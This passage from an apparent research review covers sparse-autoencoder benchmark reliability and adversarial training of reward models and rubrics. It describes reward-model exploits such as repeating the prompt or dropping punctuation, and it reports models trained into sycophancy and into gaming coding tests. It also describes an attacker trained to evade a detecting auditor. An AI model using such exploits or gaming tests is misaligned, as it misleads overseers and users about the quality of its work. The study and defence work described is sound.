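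Whether these baselines are trivial is also debatable. Each restricts only half of the autoencoder, and sparse probing reads only the encoder's output, so an autoencoder with random directions can still learn something that deserves a good probing score. The random encoder is a fairer test. Guessing would score 0.50, so the random encoder achieved about 60% of the fully trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing.

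The third baseline can still learn directions that partly match a concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to match a given concept exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial matches therefore probably don't explain most of the result, though they could explain some.

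### Could random features be useful?

A high-scoring random baseline may show only that random features are useful, in which case the high score is correct. Heap and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves. Suppose a network's input is a sparse mixture of concepts, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, the same sparse mixture along different directions. An autoencoder could correctly recover z from the random network, and its latents would be interpretable because the text itself has that structure.

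A high interpretability score is still evidence that the latents are easy to describe, but not that the autoencoder found something the network learned in training, which is what most people studying a model want to know. Both papers criticize only the metrics and leave open whether autoencoders on trained models find more than the baselines do.

### Testing metrics on known features

Artificial data can show whether a metric rises with the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on a synthetic model with 16,384 known features and measured how closely each autoencoder's directions matched the true feature directions. The table shows the rank correlation between this match and each metric, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each metric has a setting for the number of latents it uses.

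| Metric | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At the usual setting of 10 latents, TPP scores had no relation to the autoencoders' true quality. SCR did better with 10 latents, but with 500 it tended to rank better autoencoders lower. Chanin also tested the opposite of a trivial baseline, a perfect autoencoder built directly from the known features. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. On a real language model, scores on both metrics fell during training when the metrics used 500 latents. Chanin advises against using either metric.

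Sparse probing passed, but with 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable metric overall was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But when Chanin compared four variants of one autoencoder design, only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished them better than chance, and four of those were measures of reconstruction.

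The synthetic test left out automated interpretability and RAVEL, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. The restricted autoencoders came closest to fully trained ones on these two metrics. RAVEL's main score barely changed when Chanin repeated the measurement, but repeatability doesn't show that a metric measures the right thing.

Results on synthetic data can also be misleading. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the known directions when all were equally common, but on real activations it had no such advantage over its random baselines.

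### Training a reward model on attacks

A reward model for chat can't be compared with known features, and it has to withstand a search for high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains a language model to attack it. The difficulty is finding answers that are actually bad without asking a person about each one. Adv-RM uses disagreement with a second reward model. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second, the attacker earns

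R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers,

and a large penalty otherwise. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model scores very low.

Disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is large. Its correlation with quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so it was almost no help in identifying the bad ones. For the attacker's answers, the correlation was −0.70. Adv-RM therefore keeps only the cases with unusually high disagreement.

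Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting answers. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the answer that people considered worse.

| Reward model | Example of an exploit | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 27B | repeating the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | no punctuation | 79% |

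An automated check would have missed many of these. Llama 405B, acting as the judge, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron.

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each bad answer with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

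Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In a simulated setting, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that performance collapsed later. The repair raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have detected it. The whole process took three times as much computation as conventional training.

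### Exploits that survive

Disagreement between two reward models cannot reveal an exploit that fools both. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on two such exploits, sycophancy and gaming the tests in coding tasks. They measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The table gives the rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

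| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM helped, but training against the repaired reward model still made both problems worse than before. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases in the training data that the two reward models share. Reward models therefore have a patch cycle too, although the surviving exploits also worked before the repair.

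The last row shows their own method. An attacker learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, while a classifier called the auditor learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The attacker also earns more when it avoids detection. During the final training, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers:

adjusted reward = reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

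In a test on high-scoring answers, the auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%.

The auditor did better than retraining on the same attacker's answers, so better attacks explain only part of the improvement. But it mainly learned to detect the exploits it was trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length well but was only slightly better than chance at detecting test gaming. Wang and colleagues also warn that when an evaluator and a model keep adapting to each other, they can settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

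*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) measured whether training against one attack protects against others. The attacks edited a bad answer step by step until a reward model scored it above a good one. Training on a mixture of attacks cut the success rate of attacks using typos and repeated words from 93% to 63%. Attacks that swapped in plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, but they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn that a test that allows fewer edits can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

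Partial robustness still had some value. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred the model trained with the more robust reward model on 46.1% of prompts and the other trained model on 39.9%. Fixed collections such as JudgeStressTest are less demanding than these attacks because they don't involve a search for new exploits.

### Rubrics

Developers increasingly replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one question. A judge passes or fails each criterion, and the reward is the share passed. Rubrics do not prevent reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises results from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%.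 About 90% of the rubric's weight was on stating particular things, so an answer could score higher by saying more even as its accuracy fell. The test that rewarded explanations for repeating the question had a similar fault.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks and repairs rubrics before training begins. An attacker writes an answer that passes every criterion but contains a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. For example, a rubric that only checks whether the answer names the capital of France passes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. A repair agent then rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing agent finds that the rewrite preserved the other valid criteria. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

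Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The original rubrics ranked the better answer higher 70.1% of the time and the repaired ones 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. With a written answer, the system can at least check mechanically that the answer passes the old rubric and fails the new one.

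A language model still judges whether the answer is really bad, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can end up in the rubric. In later training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but GPT-4.1 judged all of them. The gains held after controls for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would have to search the trained models' answers for new exploits.

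Another method uses fewer resources and needs no attacker. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model cannot rely on the same criteria each time. A stronger judge not used in training scored the resulting models up to 3% higher on a set of hard medical questions and up to 7% higher on research questions.
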